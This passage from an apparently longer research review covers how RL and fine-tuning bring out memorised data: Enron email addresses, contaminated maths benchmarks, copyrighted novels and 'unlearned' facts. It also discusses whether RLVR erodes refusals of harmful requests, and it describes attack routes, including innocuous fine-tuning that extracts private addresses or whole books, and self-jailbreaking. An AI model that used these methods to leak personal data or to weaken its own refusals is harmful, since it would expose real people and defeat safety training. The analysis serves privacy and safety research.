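The training questions contained no addresses, so any correct address the models gave must have come from pretraining or a successful guess. A rise in correct addresses could reflect better recall, but the models may also have invented more addresses, become better at guessing them from names, refused less often, or suffered general damage that made their behaviour less constrained.

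### Did the models invent more addresses?

A model that invents plausible addresses more often will sometimes match a real one by luck, and the decoys were meant to detect this. Decoy recall stayed at zero. For Qwen3-8B, Zhang and Mireshghallah show that it stayed there throughout training while recall of real addresses rose. They conclude that the model did not become more likely to invent plausible addresses.

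The decoys do not support a conclusion that strong. A decoy counts as recalled only if the model produces exactly the right letters and digits. If, after training, the model confidently made up an address for every invented person from their first name and surname, decoy recall would still be zero. A more informative measure would be how often the model offers any address for someone who does not exist.

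The free-recall lists give better evidence. Zhang and Mireshghallah checked every address that DeepSeek-V3.1 listed against all the addresses in the corpus. The share of real addresses was 82.0% before training and 82.2% after. Those percentages match 50 real addresses out of 61 before and 83 out of 101 after, which would mean that false addresses rose from 11 to 18, roughly in proportion to the real ones. If fabrication had driven the increase in listed addresses, the share of real ones should have fallen.

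They report this check only for DeepSeek-V3.1. In free recall, the two Qwen models also produced more real addresses, but how many false ones they produced along with these is unknown.

### Did they guess from names?

Company email addresses usually follow a convention, so a model that knows it can often work out an address it has never seen. Huang, Shao and Chang (2022) showed how well this works in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* They tested GPT-Neo, an early family of open models, on 3,238 people in the Enron corpus with addresses at other organisations. They left out Enron's own addresses because the company's pattern was too easy to guess.

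When the prompt included five other people's addresses at the same organisation, the largest GPT-Neo model got 37.1% of the addresses right, while a simple rule that copied the pattern got 46.9%. The best prompt without any information about the organisation produced the right address for only 1.2% of people. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* that most reported leaks of addresses are reconstructions from clues in the prompt.

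Zhang and Mireshghallah removed the addresses that fit their six rules, which should eliminate most easy guesses. But the rules do not cover some patterns, such as a nickname in place of the full first name, or the surname followed by an initial. With up to 50 tries per person, a model could guess some of these addresses. The decoys would not reveal such guesses, because their addresses follow a different pattern.

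The reward could reinforce this kind of guessing, because a response that names several candidates is more likely to contain the correct string. If the trained models also guessed this way on the targeted probe, they would output several addresses per response and produce more real ones without having memorised any of them better. Counting the addresses in each response would show whether this happened.

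A later paper, *Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), compared two versions of GPT-2 Medium, a small, older model. One had learned the Enron email addresses of 100 people, and the other had never seen them. The second version still guessed 13 of the 100 correctly, presumably by following naming patterns. The same supervised update raised the first version's score from 42 to 63 but left the second at 13, so the update did not improve guessing in this experiment.

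Li and colleagues also found that the gain was much smaller when they paired names with random strings instead of normal addresses. Models may therefore combine memory with naming patterns, for example by recalling part of an address and filling in the rest from the name.

Guessing probably explains only a small part of the results on the targeted probe. Before training, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B seldom refused and still got only 10 of the 200 addresses right, so the remaining targets were not easy to guess. For guessing to explain the 43 additional people whose addresses DeepSeek-V3.1 got right, training on trivia questions would have had to make it much better at deriving unusual addresses.

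Guessing may also affect the free-recall results, although Zhang and Mireshghallah argue that it doesn't, because the prompt names no one and so contains no clue to a particular address. The prompt asks for each address together with its owner's name, and once the model has written an employee's name, it can derive the address from Enron's usual pattern. The check also accepts any address in the corpus, and Zhang and Mireshghallah describe removing guessable addresses only for the 200 targets. The increase in free recall may therefore come partly from the model naming more employees. The model is still disclosing real people's contact details, but the increase is weaker evidence that the addresses themselves came from memory.

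### Did they refuse less?

Instruct models often refuse to give out personal details. If RL makes a model refuse less often, it will disclose more addresses even if it remembers them no better than before. The remedy depends on which has changed, because additional safety training could restore refusals but would not undo better recall.

DeepSeek-V3.1 provides the strongest evidence against this explanation. Its refusal rate was 8.78% both before and after training, while the number of people whose address it gave more than doubled. Even before training, more than 90% of its responses contained no refusal phrase, and it seems to have had 50 attempts at each person's address, so refusals probably blocked few addresses.

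The rise in recall in the Qwen models remains partly unexplained. Refusals by Qwen3-8B fell from 86.33% to 81.20%, so the share of responses without a refusal rose by about 38%. For Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, the same share rose by about 6%. Unless the additional responses were more accurate than the rest, they could not explain a tenfold rise in recall in one model and a 2.7-fold rise in the other.

But the additional responses may have been more accurate. A model might refuse most often when it recognises a real person, whose address it may also know. If the refusal rate covers all 10,000 sampled responses (200 people × five phrasings × ten samples), Qwen3-8B refused 513 fewer times after training. Nine correct answers among those 513 additional responses, each for a different person, would account for its entire gain.

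Zhang and Mireshghallah did not measure refusal on free recall, because an empty list could mean either that the model declined or that it knew no addresses. Qwen3-8B listed no real addresses before training, but it may have been declining, since it also refused most targeted requests. The rise from 5 to 65 addresses in Qwen3.5-397B-A17B may also reflect the model declining less rather than knowing more addresses.

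The refusal count relies on a fixed set of phrases, so for all three models it can miss evasive responses, such as a suggestion to look in a company directory. If DeepSeek-V3.1 replaced evasions with attempts to answer, which the reward favours, its disclosures could rise while its measured refusal rate stayed the same. Researchers could check this by counting how many responses contain an address before and after training.

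### Did training damage the models?

RL on a narrow task can harm a model's other abilities, and a damaged model may behave unpredictably. Zhang and Mireshghallah therefore gave the models 60 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, at every evaluation. The questions covered school geography, world history and college biology. During training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy varied between 78% and 89%, with no lasting decline.

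This makes severe damage unlikely but can't exclude a modest loss, since each question is worth 1.7 percentage points and the scores varied by about six questions. Zhang and Mireshghallah describe the test as a check on reasoning, but these three subjects mostly require knowledge.

With no KL penalty, an instruct model might also drift back towards simply continuing text, as it did before instruction tuning. It could still do well on MMLU, because models without instruction tuning can also answer multiple-choice questions. This drift could raise the targeted probe's result, because models are most likely to reproduce training data when they simply continue text, and three of the probe's five phrasings are unfinished sentences that an address would complete. Comparing results for these with results for the direct requests would show whether the gain depends on the drift, but Zhang and Mireshghallah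 give only the combined result.

Together, the checks make it likely that RL increased recall of real addresses, most clearly in DeepSeek-V3.1. They do not confirm Zhang and Mireshghallah's suggestion that the change was selective. RL on facts also improves recall of films, composers and capitals, so the simplest explanation is that RL made stored facts in general easier to recall, including the addresses.

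### How far the result extends

The training data contains no email addresses, but Zhang and Mireshghallah go further and describe it as free of any personal information. The example question in their paper asks for a named person's birthday, which many definitions of PII would include. Other published examples from *The FACTS Leaderboard* ask for a musician's home town, a boxer's record and the boiling point of a chemical. Training on such facts about public figures is harmless.

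The form of the training questions matters more. Many of them give a person's name and ask for a short fact about that person, as the targeted probe does. The training may have taught the models to answer that type of question from memory, including when the probe asked for email addresses. If so, the transfer is narrower than the contrast between trivia and private data suggests.

A mathematics problem, by contrast, supplies the information needed for the answer, and the model has to work out the result. RL on mathematics therefore gives less direct practice in recalling facts about people, although it could still affect recall in other ways. Zhang and Mireshghallah did not train any model on mathematics, so their figures are not evidence about the effects of mathematics-only RL.

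They also did not train a model on the same questions with SFT. SFT had achieved almost nothing in the traversal experiment, but Li and colleagues obtained their gains with supervised training, so RL is evidently not the only way to make stored addresses more accessible. However, their largest model had only 4 billion parameters, and their training examples were pairs of names and email addresses. The two studies can't show which method carries the greater risk. Training models on the same trivia questions with both methods would be a fairer comparison.

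### The choice of checkpoint

The reported checkpoint is the one with the highest recall on the targeted probe, so the results look somewhat better than a typical checkpoint's would. Fifteen passes through the questions take nearly 1,000 training steps, enough for about 66 evaluations, and the highest of 66 noisy scores will be above average even if training has not changed the model's recall.

Choosing the checkpoint and measuring its recall on the same people cannot explain the whole increase. If DeepSeek-V3.1 had a constant recall of 0.155 and each evaluation were an independent draw of 200 people, the highest count in 66 evaluations would typically be about 43 people, well short of 74. But each training run used only one random seed, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Choosing the checkpoint on one set of people and measuring it on another would remove the selection bias.

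The choice is reasonable for measuring worst-case disclosure, since an attacker could try many checkpoints and keep the one that leaks most. But a developer would normally choose a checkpoint by its performance on the intended task, and Zhang and Mireshghallah do not report how much that checkpoint would have disclosed.

### Does the effect grow with size?

Zhang and Mireshghallah report that the effect grows with model size. This holds for absolute gains on the targeted probe, where the smallest, middle and largest models disclosed addresses for 9, 17 and 43 more people. These counts rose by factors of 10, 2.7 and 2.4, so the relative gains shrank with size. On free recall, the middle model gained the most, with 60 more addresses, compared with 33 for the largest and 16 for the smallest.

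Three models are also too few to separate the effect of size from the effects of other differences. Zhang and Mireshghallah acknowledge that the models differ in family, architecture and pretraining data. The two larger models were also trained with a learning rate eight times that of Qwen3-8B, so their weights may have changed more.

Within a single family, larger models do disclose more to begin with. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, found this for Enron data in Pythia, a family of open models that differ mainly in size. Huang and colleagues found it in GPT-Neo. Given the 200 tokens that came before an address in the corpus, the smallest GPT-Neo model completed 1.1% of the addresses correctly, the middle one 5.5% and the largest 8.8%. A larger model therefore probably has more stored addresses for RL to bring out. Testing whether RL also brings out a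 larger share of them would require several sizes of one family with the same training.

### Other people and other kinds of data

The evidence comes only from one company's email addresses, and a response counts only if it contains the exact address. Results may differ for phone numbers, home addresses and medical details, and a model can reveal something about a person without reproducing an exact string.

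Email addresses in the Enron corpus are probably easier to extract than most, because the corpus is public and copies of it are common in collections of training text. Makhlouf and colleagues found that extraction rises with the number of times an item appears in the training data. Someone whose address appeared once on an obscure page is therefore probably at lower risk than an Enron employee who sent hundreds of messages.

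Zhang and Mireshghallah warn that an attacker could exploit the effect just by fine-tuning a model on innocuous questions. This could be useful against a model trained on text the attacker cannot get, but not for finding Enron addresses, because anyone can download that corpus. A company might, for instance, train a model on its own correspondence and let outsiders fine-tune it. Screening the outsiders' training data for harmful content would not help, because questions about musicians and boxers would pass.

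A developer could also cause the effect by accident and not notice it, because tests of refusal and general ability would show little change. *Privacy Collapse* describes a similar problem, in which ordinary fine-tuning made models share users' information inappropriately while their scores on standard safety and capability tests stayed high. That problem concerns judgement about what to share in a given context, not recall of memorised data.

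### Later evidence

Zhang and Mireshghallah published the paper in August 2026 and have revised it twice without changing the results. No independent replication appears to have come out by early December. Related studies suggest that the effect depends on the kind of training.

*Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) trained two Pythia models on text that the models had generated themselves. The models became more capable but reproduced far fewer passages from pretraining word for word. The test gave a model the beginning of a passage and took its single most likely continuation. The result shows that further training can improve a model while making some memorised text harder to extract. It doesn't contradict the Enron result, because long passages and name-address pairs may respond differently to training.

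*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) comes closer to ordinary RLVR. It compares two versions of OLMo 2, only one of which had seen certain documents. Both went through the model's full post-training, which includes two stages of RLVR. Afterwards, a detector used to tell which version had seen a document kept about three quarters of its advantage over chance. So post-training didn't erase the traces of the documents or make them clearer overall.

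Post-training did change which documents left the strongest traces. The correlation with the original pattern was 0.59 after SFT, 0.34 after preference tuning and 0.32 after RLVR, so most of the change came before RLVR. This suggests that RLVR in a standard recipe may disturb memorised material only a little. But these traces are evidence that a model has seen a document, and don't measure how easily it can be made to reproduce it. A model could show the same traces of an email address before and after RL and still become much more likely to give the address when asked.

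## Memorised answers, books and "deleted" facts that resurface

The Enron results don't show whether RL is unusual in bringing out memorised material, but other experiments suggest that it is not. After supervised fine-tuning, models have reproduced long passages of copyrighted novels, and brief training on harmless text has restored facts that researchers had tried to remove. RL can also teach a model to withhold memorised material by rewarding it for doing so.

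Training on mathematics has a memorisation problem of its own, because some models have memorised the problems that researchers use to test them.

### Benchmark answers

A benchmark is contaminated if its problems or their solutions were in a model's pretraining data. The model can then answer from memory, so a higher score after RL may reflect better recall instead of better reasoning.

In 2025 experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on standard mathematics tests even when the training rewarded its answers at random or rewarded wrong answers, which is one reason to suspect contamination. Such spurious rewards did little for Llama models. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind *The Invisible Leash*, considered two explanations in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. Qwen2.5 might be so good at mathematics that almost any training helps it, or it might have memorised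 the tests.

Researchers tested for memorisation by showing the models only the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 competition problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced the text in 3.8% of cases and answered correctly in 2.4%. On a May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, which is newer than Qwen2.5, the Qwen model completed none of the problems and answered 2% correctly. Easily guessed endings probably don't explain much of Qwen's score on MATH-500, since Llama should have been able to guess them too.

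Wu and colleagues then needed problems that no model could have seen. They wrote a program that generates random arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 steps, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of these at a time, keeping 300 for validation. The answers often have many decimals, so a right-or-wrong check would almost never give a reward. They used a graded score instead, where $a$ is the model's answer, $b$ is the correct one and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

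$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

If the correct answer is 10, an answer of 10.1 earns 1 − 0.05 − 0.005 = 0.945.

With accurate rewards, the model improved steadily, and its average reward eventually exceeded the best of 16 samples from the original model. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain, and inverted rewards caused performance to collapse. Wu and colleagues conclude that spurious rewards had helped on MATH-500 because the model already had the answers.

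The comparison is imperfect because long decimal arithmetic differs from competition problems in more than being new, and because the two experiments scored answers differently. Part of the gain on MATH-500 also came from prompt format rather than memory or reasoning. The original Qwen model did much worse when its prompts used the official chat format, and much of the apparent gain from RL only raised its score to what it already achieved without that format.

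Wu and colleagues also suggest how random rewards could favour memorised answers. On average, a random reward pushes a token's probability up as often as down. Once the probability has risen or fallen by more than 20%, clipping cancels some of the pushes that would move it further in the same direction. A token at 0.85 cannot rise by 20%, because that would take it above 1, so it loses only downward pushes and drifts upwards. A token at 0.5 can reach both limits, so it has no such bias. Memorised answers consist largely of high-probability tokens, so training would make them more likely still. This effect can occur only when training makes several updates per batch.

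### How spurious rewards bring out memorised answers

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for the mechanism inside a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with spurious rewards. The study first measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. As training with incorrect rewards went on, the perplexity of the correct answers to MATH-500 fell, while the perplexity of the full text, including the problems, rose. So the model became better at predicting the answers even though it became worse at predicting the problems. In Llama and OLMo both measures rose, as would be expected if the training only damaged the models.

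The researchers then copied activations from the trained model into the original, one layer at a time, and checked whether the original gave the right answer. Copying worked well up to layer 20 and much less well from layer 21 onwards. It also worked better for the feed-forward blocks, which are thought to store much of a model's factual knowledge, than for the attention heads. Yan and colleagues infer that layers 18–20 trigger the retrieval of a memorised answer and that the later layers adapt to the resulting signal.

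To test this, they put the original weights back into some layers of the trained model and gave it questions that the model had got wrong before RL and right afterwards. Restoring layers 18–20 cut accuracy from 98% to 86% on MATH-500 and from 88% to 72% on MinervaMath, another mathematics test. Restoring layers 21–22 cut it by only 6 and 10 points. Neither change affected accuracy on LiveMathBench.

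These results support a role for the middle layers, but they leave the mechanism less settled than Yan and colleagues suggest:

- The original model answered 78% of the selected MATH-500 questions correctly in this test, although the selection was meant to contain questions it had failed. Many of those answers were evidently within its reach before RL.
- When only layers 18–22 kept their RL weights, accuracy on MinervaMath was 46%, below the original model's 50%. Those layers alone do not carry the improvement.
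- Yan and colleagues treat MinervaMath as contaminated, but Wu and colleagues found little sign of this. Given 60% of a problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 0.4% of them exactly, against none for Llama.

Yan and colleagues ran a more selective test that avoids some of these problems. They trained a detector for memorised questions and weakened 50 neurons in layer 19 only when it fired. The detector fired on 79 of 128 MATH-500 questions that the model had newly got right, and the model then got 19 of those 79 wrong. The detector never fired on AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench. At least some of the gains on MATH-500 therefore seem to depend on a pathway that the model does not use for new problems.

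This is the closest existing evidence that RL on mathematics can make a model reproduce memorised text. But the text is itself mathematics, and the effect appears in Qwen models that had memorised the tests, not in Llama or OLMo. The evidence does not show that the same training would make a model reproduce a memorised email address.

### Copyrighted books

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, without RL, to expand plot summaries into full passages, a task a company might well choose for a writing assistant. They then gave the models summaries of passages from 81 other copyrighted books and measured how much of the original wording the models reproduced. The prompts contained no text from the books except phrases that happened to appear in the summaries.

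Their measure, book memorisation coverage, is the share of a book's words that the model reproduces in runs of at least five consecutive words. Suppose that a whole book consisted of this sentence of 12 words:

*The grey cat slept under the warm stove until the rain stopped.*

If the model writes "A grey cat slept under the warm blanket until the rain stopped", the run from "grey" to "warm" matches six words and counts. The last four words also match, but that run is too short to count. Coverage is therefore 6/12, or 50%. If another sample contains "warm stove until the rain", it covers four more words and raises coverage to 10/12, or 83%. Words that repeat the prompt don't count, so if the summary had contained "cat slept under the warm", the first sample would have added nothing, because only "grey" would be left.

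Liu and colleagues combined 100 samples for every passage, so some matches occur by chance. Two unrelated books cover 0.90% of each other on average, but the fine-tuned models' output for one book covers 11.10% of an unrelated book because there is so much of it. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o scored 7.36% on the test books, too low to indicate memorised text, and never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words.

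After fine-tuning on other books by the same author, average coverage across the three models was 35%. When the models were trained only on novels by Haruki Murakami and tested on 51 books by 32 other authors, the average was 49%. Five other randomly chosen pairs of training and test authors gave similar results. The two groups of test books differ, and the second includes more bestsellers, so the higher average does not mean that books by authors absent from the fine-tuning data are easier to extract. Books with more Goodreads ratings tended to have higher coverage (a rank correlation of 0.70).

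Most of this coverage consists of short phrases. In the Murakami experiment, 77% of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more, or roughly 3% of an average book. But a few books were reproduced almost in full. GPT-4o reproduced 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of at least 50 words, and the longest passage from any book exceeded 460 words, which is too long to match by chance.

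To find out what the training text has to contain, Liu and colleagues compared Murakami's novels with two alternatives, testing each on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. Models trained on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels reproduced about as much of Atwood's book as models trained on Murakami. Training on machine-generated stories raised coverage only slightly and produced almost no long passages. Woolf's novels were almost certainly in the pretraining data and the machine-generated stories were not, so Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on familiar text restores a model's access to what it memorised in pretraining.

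The explanation is plausible, but the comparison uses only one test book, and the two kinds of training text also differ in style. The synthetic stories come from the SimpleStories collection, so they may have taught the models a simpler style, further from Atwood's. Training on literary novels that no model has seen would distinguish between the two explanations.

Llama-3.1-405B's developer released both the pretrained weights and the instruct version, so coverage can be compared at each stage. The pretrained model reached coverage of up to 92%, with one run of 2,680 words. The instruct version's coverage was 10.5–24.5%, partly within the range expected by chance. Fine-tuning that version on Murakami raised coverage to 49.7–80.3%. Instruction tuning had thus made the books hard to extract without removing them from the weights.

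This seems to conflict with the traversal experiment, in which SFT barely improved access to stored facts, but the training data may explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues trained on facts that their model had probably never seen, so SFT could only teach it to produce unfamiliar answers. A novel from the pretraining data, by contrast, gives the model practice in recalling text it has already stored. RL provides this practice automatically because it reinforces only answers that the model itself produces. If this is right, the familiarity of the training answers matters more than the choice between SFT and RL, but this is an inference from separate experiments with different models and tasks.

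### Removed facts that return

Developers sometimes need to remove material from a trained model, for example after a privacy request or a copyright claim. Retraining the model without the material would be reliable but is usually far too expensive. Machine unlearning methods instead adjust the existing model to behave as if it had never been trained on the material. One simple method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training to make the model less likely to produce the unwanted text.

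The removal often doesn't last. Fine-tuning a model on text that doesn't contain the removed material can restore it, an effect called benign relearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers removed a passage of a Harry Potter novel from a model, then fine-tuned the model on general descriptions of the characters. The model reproduced the passage again. In another case, training on subjects such as chemistry restored a model's knowledge of business.

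Further training can restore facts removed from a model, and Yoon and colleagues found that this depends less on the topic of the training data than many researchers had assumed. The main support for that assumption came from BLUR, a benchmark that sorts training sets by how closely they relate to the removed material. The sets also differ in size, and each model trained for one pass through its set, so models with larger sets received more updates. When Yoon and colleagues allowed the same number of updates for every set and recorded the highest recovery, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, the meaningless filler text "Lorem ipsum" restored about as much as text about the characters.

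They then compared topic and sentence form directly, using a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. A version of Llama 2 had learned all of them. The researchers made it unlearn ten of the authors and tested whether it could still name them from details such as their date and place of birth. Then they fine-tuned it on one of two sets:

- The first covered the same topic, with other questions about the removed authors, such as where a named author was born.
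- The second had the same form, with questions asking for an author's full name, but about authors the model had not been made to forget.

To measure similarity of form, they counted the single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, divided the count by the length of the longer text, and subtracted the result from 1. The second set scored 0.45 against the test questions, and the first set scored 0.23.

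The set with the same form restored more names than the set on the same topic under all three unlearning methods tested. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, for example, it restored names within a few updates, while the set on the same topic restored none. The difference is striking because the first set contained the removed authors' names.

Yoon and colleagues conclude that sentence structure drives relearning more than topic does. But their question sets also differ in two other ways. The same-form questions ask for the same kind of fact as the test, so the model is trained to give a name in response to biographical details. The same-topic questions often go from name to birthplace, while the test goes from birthplace to name, so the reversal curse could explain part of why they failed. The result still suggests that training on questions of one type can bring back answers to similar questions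 about other people. The same may have happened in the Enron experiment, where many training questions resembled the targeted probe.

The finding led Yoon and colleagues to rephrase the unwanted questions in many ways before unlearning. The facts were then less likely to return, and the unlearning was faster and did less damage to the model's other abilities.

### Suppression and erasure

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers one explanation for why removed facts come back so easily, based on small models trained on an artificial grammar. After pretraining, the models used each of several equivalent rules equally often. The researchers then fine-tuned them on text that followed only half the rules. The models soon stopped using the other rules but could still interpret text that followed them, and their internal representations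 of those rules hardly changed. These representations started to break down only after orders of magnitude more training.

The time until a rule disappeared from the output was inversely proportional to the learning rate, while the time until its representation decayed was inversely proportional to the learning rate squared. At a tenth of the learning rate, suppression takes about ten times as long and erasure about a hundred times as long. A model pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one behaved similarly. These experiments used SFT, but they show in principle how a model can stop giving an answer long before it loses the underlying information.

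*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested how far real unlearning methods can be reversed. In Yi-6B, one method cut accuracy on the unwanted text from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the learning rate. One pass of fine-tuning on the same text brought it back to about 77%. That is weak evidence that the information had survived, because the fine-tuning could have taught it again. Training on unrelated data also restored performance, though more slowly, which is stronger evidence.

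Some unlearning did prove irreversible. In some tests with a long series of removal requests, the models lost much of their general ability along with the unwanted knowledge, and brief retraining could not restore either. The ideal is to remove the unwanted material permanently and leave everything else intact, which Xu and colleagues call exceptionally difficult. They report one case that seemed to achieve this. However, they call unlearning irreversible when a limited amount of retraining fails to undo it, so even this case does not prove that the information was gone.

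### Rewarding a model for withholding

RL can itself be used for unlearning. *RULE* (2025) rewards a model for refusing questions about the unwanted subject and for answering other questions normally. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) introduces PURGE, which uses a simpler check. Another language model compiles a list of names and phrases related to the subject, and an answer gets a reward of 1 if it contains none of them and 0 otherwise. Apart from this reward, the training is ordinary GRPO.

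In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works by training Phi-3-Mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, to forget 20 subjects, including the novelist Stephen King. The scores below, from 0 to 1, measure how much of the correct answer the model's output contains.

| Test | Original | PURGE | Best new reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted facts, fill in the blank | 0.657 | 0.372 | 0.346 |
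| Unwanted facts, direct questions | 0.539 | 0.365 | 0.350 |
| Unwanted facts, adversarial prompts | 0.629 | 0.408 | 0.390 |
| Related facts to keep, fill in the blank | 0.604 | 0.458 | 0.473 |
| Related facts to keep, direct questions | 0.537 | 0.504 | 0.498 |

Every method reduced disclosure, but even the best left the score at more than half its original value. That method also made the model worse at completing sentences about related subjects it was supposed to remember. The best new reward penalises words more heavily the more central they are to the subject. It matched PURGE's final result in a third as many training steps, although the final scores differ much less than scores vary between subjects.

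These scores can't show whether a model avoids giving the facts by giving useful general answers or by refusing everything. Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, therefore trained Qwen2.5 models with four different rewards and had another language model classify their answers to new questions. The table gives median results over ten subjects for the 3-billion-parameter model. An answer can belong to more than one category.

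| What the reward favours | Useful on the broader topic | Reveals unwanted facts | Refuses or avoids the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out listed words | 60.0% | 32.5% | 73.3% |
| Leaving out listed words without refusing | 95.0% | 45.0% | 32.5% |
| A useful general answer, as judged by another model | 98.3% | 1.7% | 82.5% |
| Refusing | 6.7% | 0% | 100% |

Before unlearning, the models revealed unwanted facts in nearly all their answers. The standard benchmark showed a reduction for all four rewards, with similar drops in the median score for two of them: 0.32 for leaving out certain words and 0.26 for refusing. However, the model rewarded for leaving out words still revealed the facts in a third of its answers, while the one rewarded for refusing refused every question. A word list also misses paraphrases and alternative names, so a model can earn the full reward while still revealing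 a fact.

The third reward worked best, but most of the larger models needed preparation first. They initially gave the unwanted facts in practically every sample, so GRPO had nothing to reinforce. Sampling 32 answers per question instead of 8 did not help in trial runs with the word-list reward. Balbastre and colleagues solved the problem by first using SFT to make general answers more common. Without that step, the third reward worked for only one of the 3-billion-parameter models and none of the 7-billion-parameter ones. RL therefore cannot teach a model to withhold facts that it always gives, for the same reason that it cannot teach entirely unfamiliar facts.

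Neither Zaradoukas and colleagues nor Balbastre and colleagues fine-tuned their models again after unlearning to see whether the facts returned. The rewards depend only on what a model writes, so the training does not directly reward erasing the facts. A model that has learned to withhold a person's details might disclose them again after harmless training on something else.

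## Whether models still refuse harmful requests

Safety training teaches an instruct model to decline harmful requests, even when it has the knowledge to fulfil them. Several studies have found that SFT on harmless data can weaken these refusals, but researchers disagree about whether RLVR does the same.

Cho and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does not make models more likely to fulfill harmful requests. But *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) reports that models fulfilled 60–95% of harmful requests after being trained to reason on mathematics and code, up from less than 5% before. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because most of Yong and Bach's models learned to reason through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The few direct measurements indicate that RL on mathematics weakens an instruct model's refusals slightly, and much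 less than SFT on reasoning traces does.

### The argument that RLVR preserves safety

Cho and colleagues treat every answer as following one of a limited number of paths, such as refusing or complying in a particular way. For a prompt $x$, each path $r$ has a fixed expected reward $g_x(r)$ and a fixed probability $s_x(r)$ of being safe. RLVR maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting model. The distribution over paths that achieves the maximum is

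$$p^\star(r\mid x)=\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(r\mid x)\,e^{g_x(r)/\beta}}{\sum_{r'}p_{\mathrm{ref}}(r'\mid x)\,e^{g_x(r')/\beta}}$$

The formula multiplies each path's original probability by a weight $w=e^{g/\beta}$ that grows with the path's reward, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller $\beta$ increases the effect of differences in reward.

The expected safety after training is therefore $\mathbb{E}[sw]/\mathbb{E}[w]$, with both averages taken over the starting model's answers. Since $\mathbb{E}[sw]$ equals $\mathbb{E}[s]\,\mathbb{E}[w]$ plus the covariance of $s$ and $w$, the change in safety is

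$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}[s]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[s]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[w]}$$

Safety falls if unsafe paths tend to earn more reward than safe ones, and rises if they tend to earn less. Suppose a model refuses a prompt 90% of the time, refusals earn 0, complying answers earn 0.5 on average, and $\beta$ is 0.5.

- A refusal has a weight of $e^0 = 1$ and a complying answer has a weight of $e^{0.5/0.5} \approx 2.718$.
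- The mean weight is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2.718 ≈ 1.172.
- The covariance is 0.9 − 0.9 × 1.172 ≈ −0.155, and dividing it by 1.172 gives −0.132.
- The refusal rate falls by about 13 points, from 90% to 77%.

If refusing and complying earned the same reward, all the weights would be equal and the refusal rate would stay at 90%. Cho and colleagues argue that a well-designed verifiable reward nearly meets this condition, because it is zero outside the task it targets. Safety and success are then independent, so their covariance is zero and safety does not change.

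They prove that when independence fails, the change cannot exceed the square root of the χ² divergence, another measure of how far the new distribution has moved from the old one. In the example, this limit is 44 points and the actual change is 13.

### What the argument leaves open

The mathematics is correct, but it applies only to prompts in the training set. If these are all arithmetic problems, practically every answer is harmless, so the covariance is zero and safety on those prompts trivially stays the same. According to the formula, training would preserve refusals if developers added harmful requests to the training set and gave every answer to them the same score, because the KL penalty would then hold the model at its starting behaviour. Without such requests, refusals depend on how the training carries over to other prompts, which the formula does not describe.

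Independence can also fail when a training set mixes subjects. A refusal scores zero on a checkable question because it never contains the correct answer. If the model declines some checkable questions about chemistry or computer security, complying will score higher than refusing.

The size of $\beta$ matters even more. Cho and colleagues used 0.0001 for their 7-billion-parameter models and 0.001 for their 32-billion-parameter model. At 0.001, a reward difference of 0.001 cuts the refusal rate in the example from 90% to 77%, and a difference of 0.01 cuts it to 0.04%. The χ² limit then rises to about 300 points, which is too high to rule out any change in the refusal rate. The formula does not apply to the many recipes that set $\beta$ to zero.

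However, real training may never get near the optimum that the formula describes. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that GRPO can compare safe with unsafe answers only if a group contains both. If the model refuses with probability $p$, a group of $G$ answers contains both with probability $1-p^G-(1-p)^G$. With groups of eight, that is 57% for a prompt the model refuses 90% of the time, but only 8% for one it refuses 99% of the time. So even if a reward favoured compliance, GRPO would seldom have a complying answer to reinforce on prompts that the model refuses reliably.

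The theory therefore shows how a reward could weaken refusals or leave them unchanged, but it can't predict which will happen after training on mathematics.

### Measurements before and after RLVR

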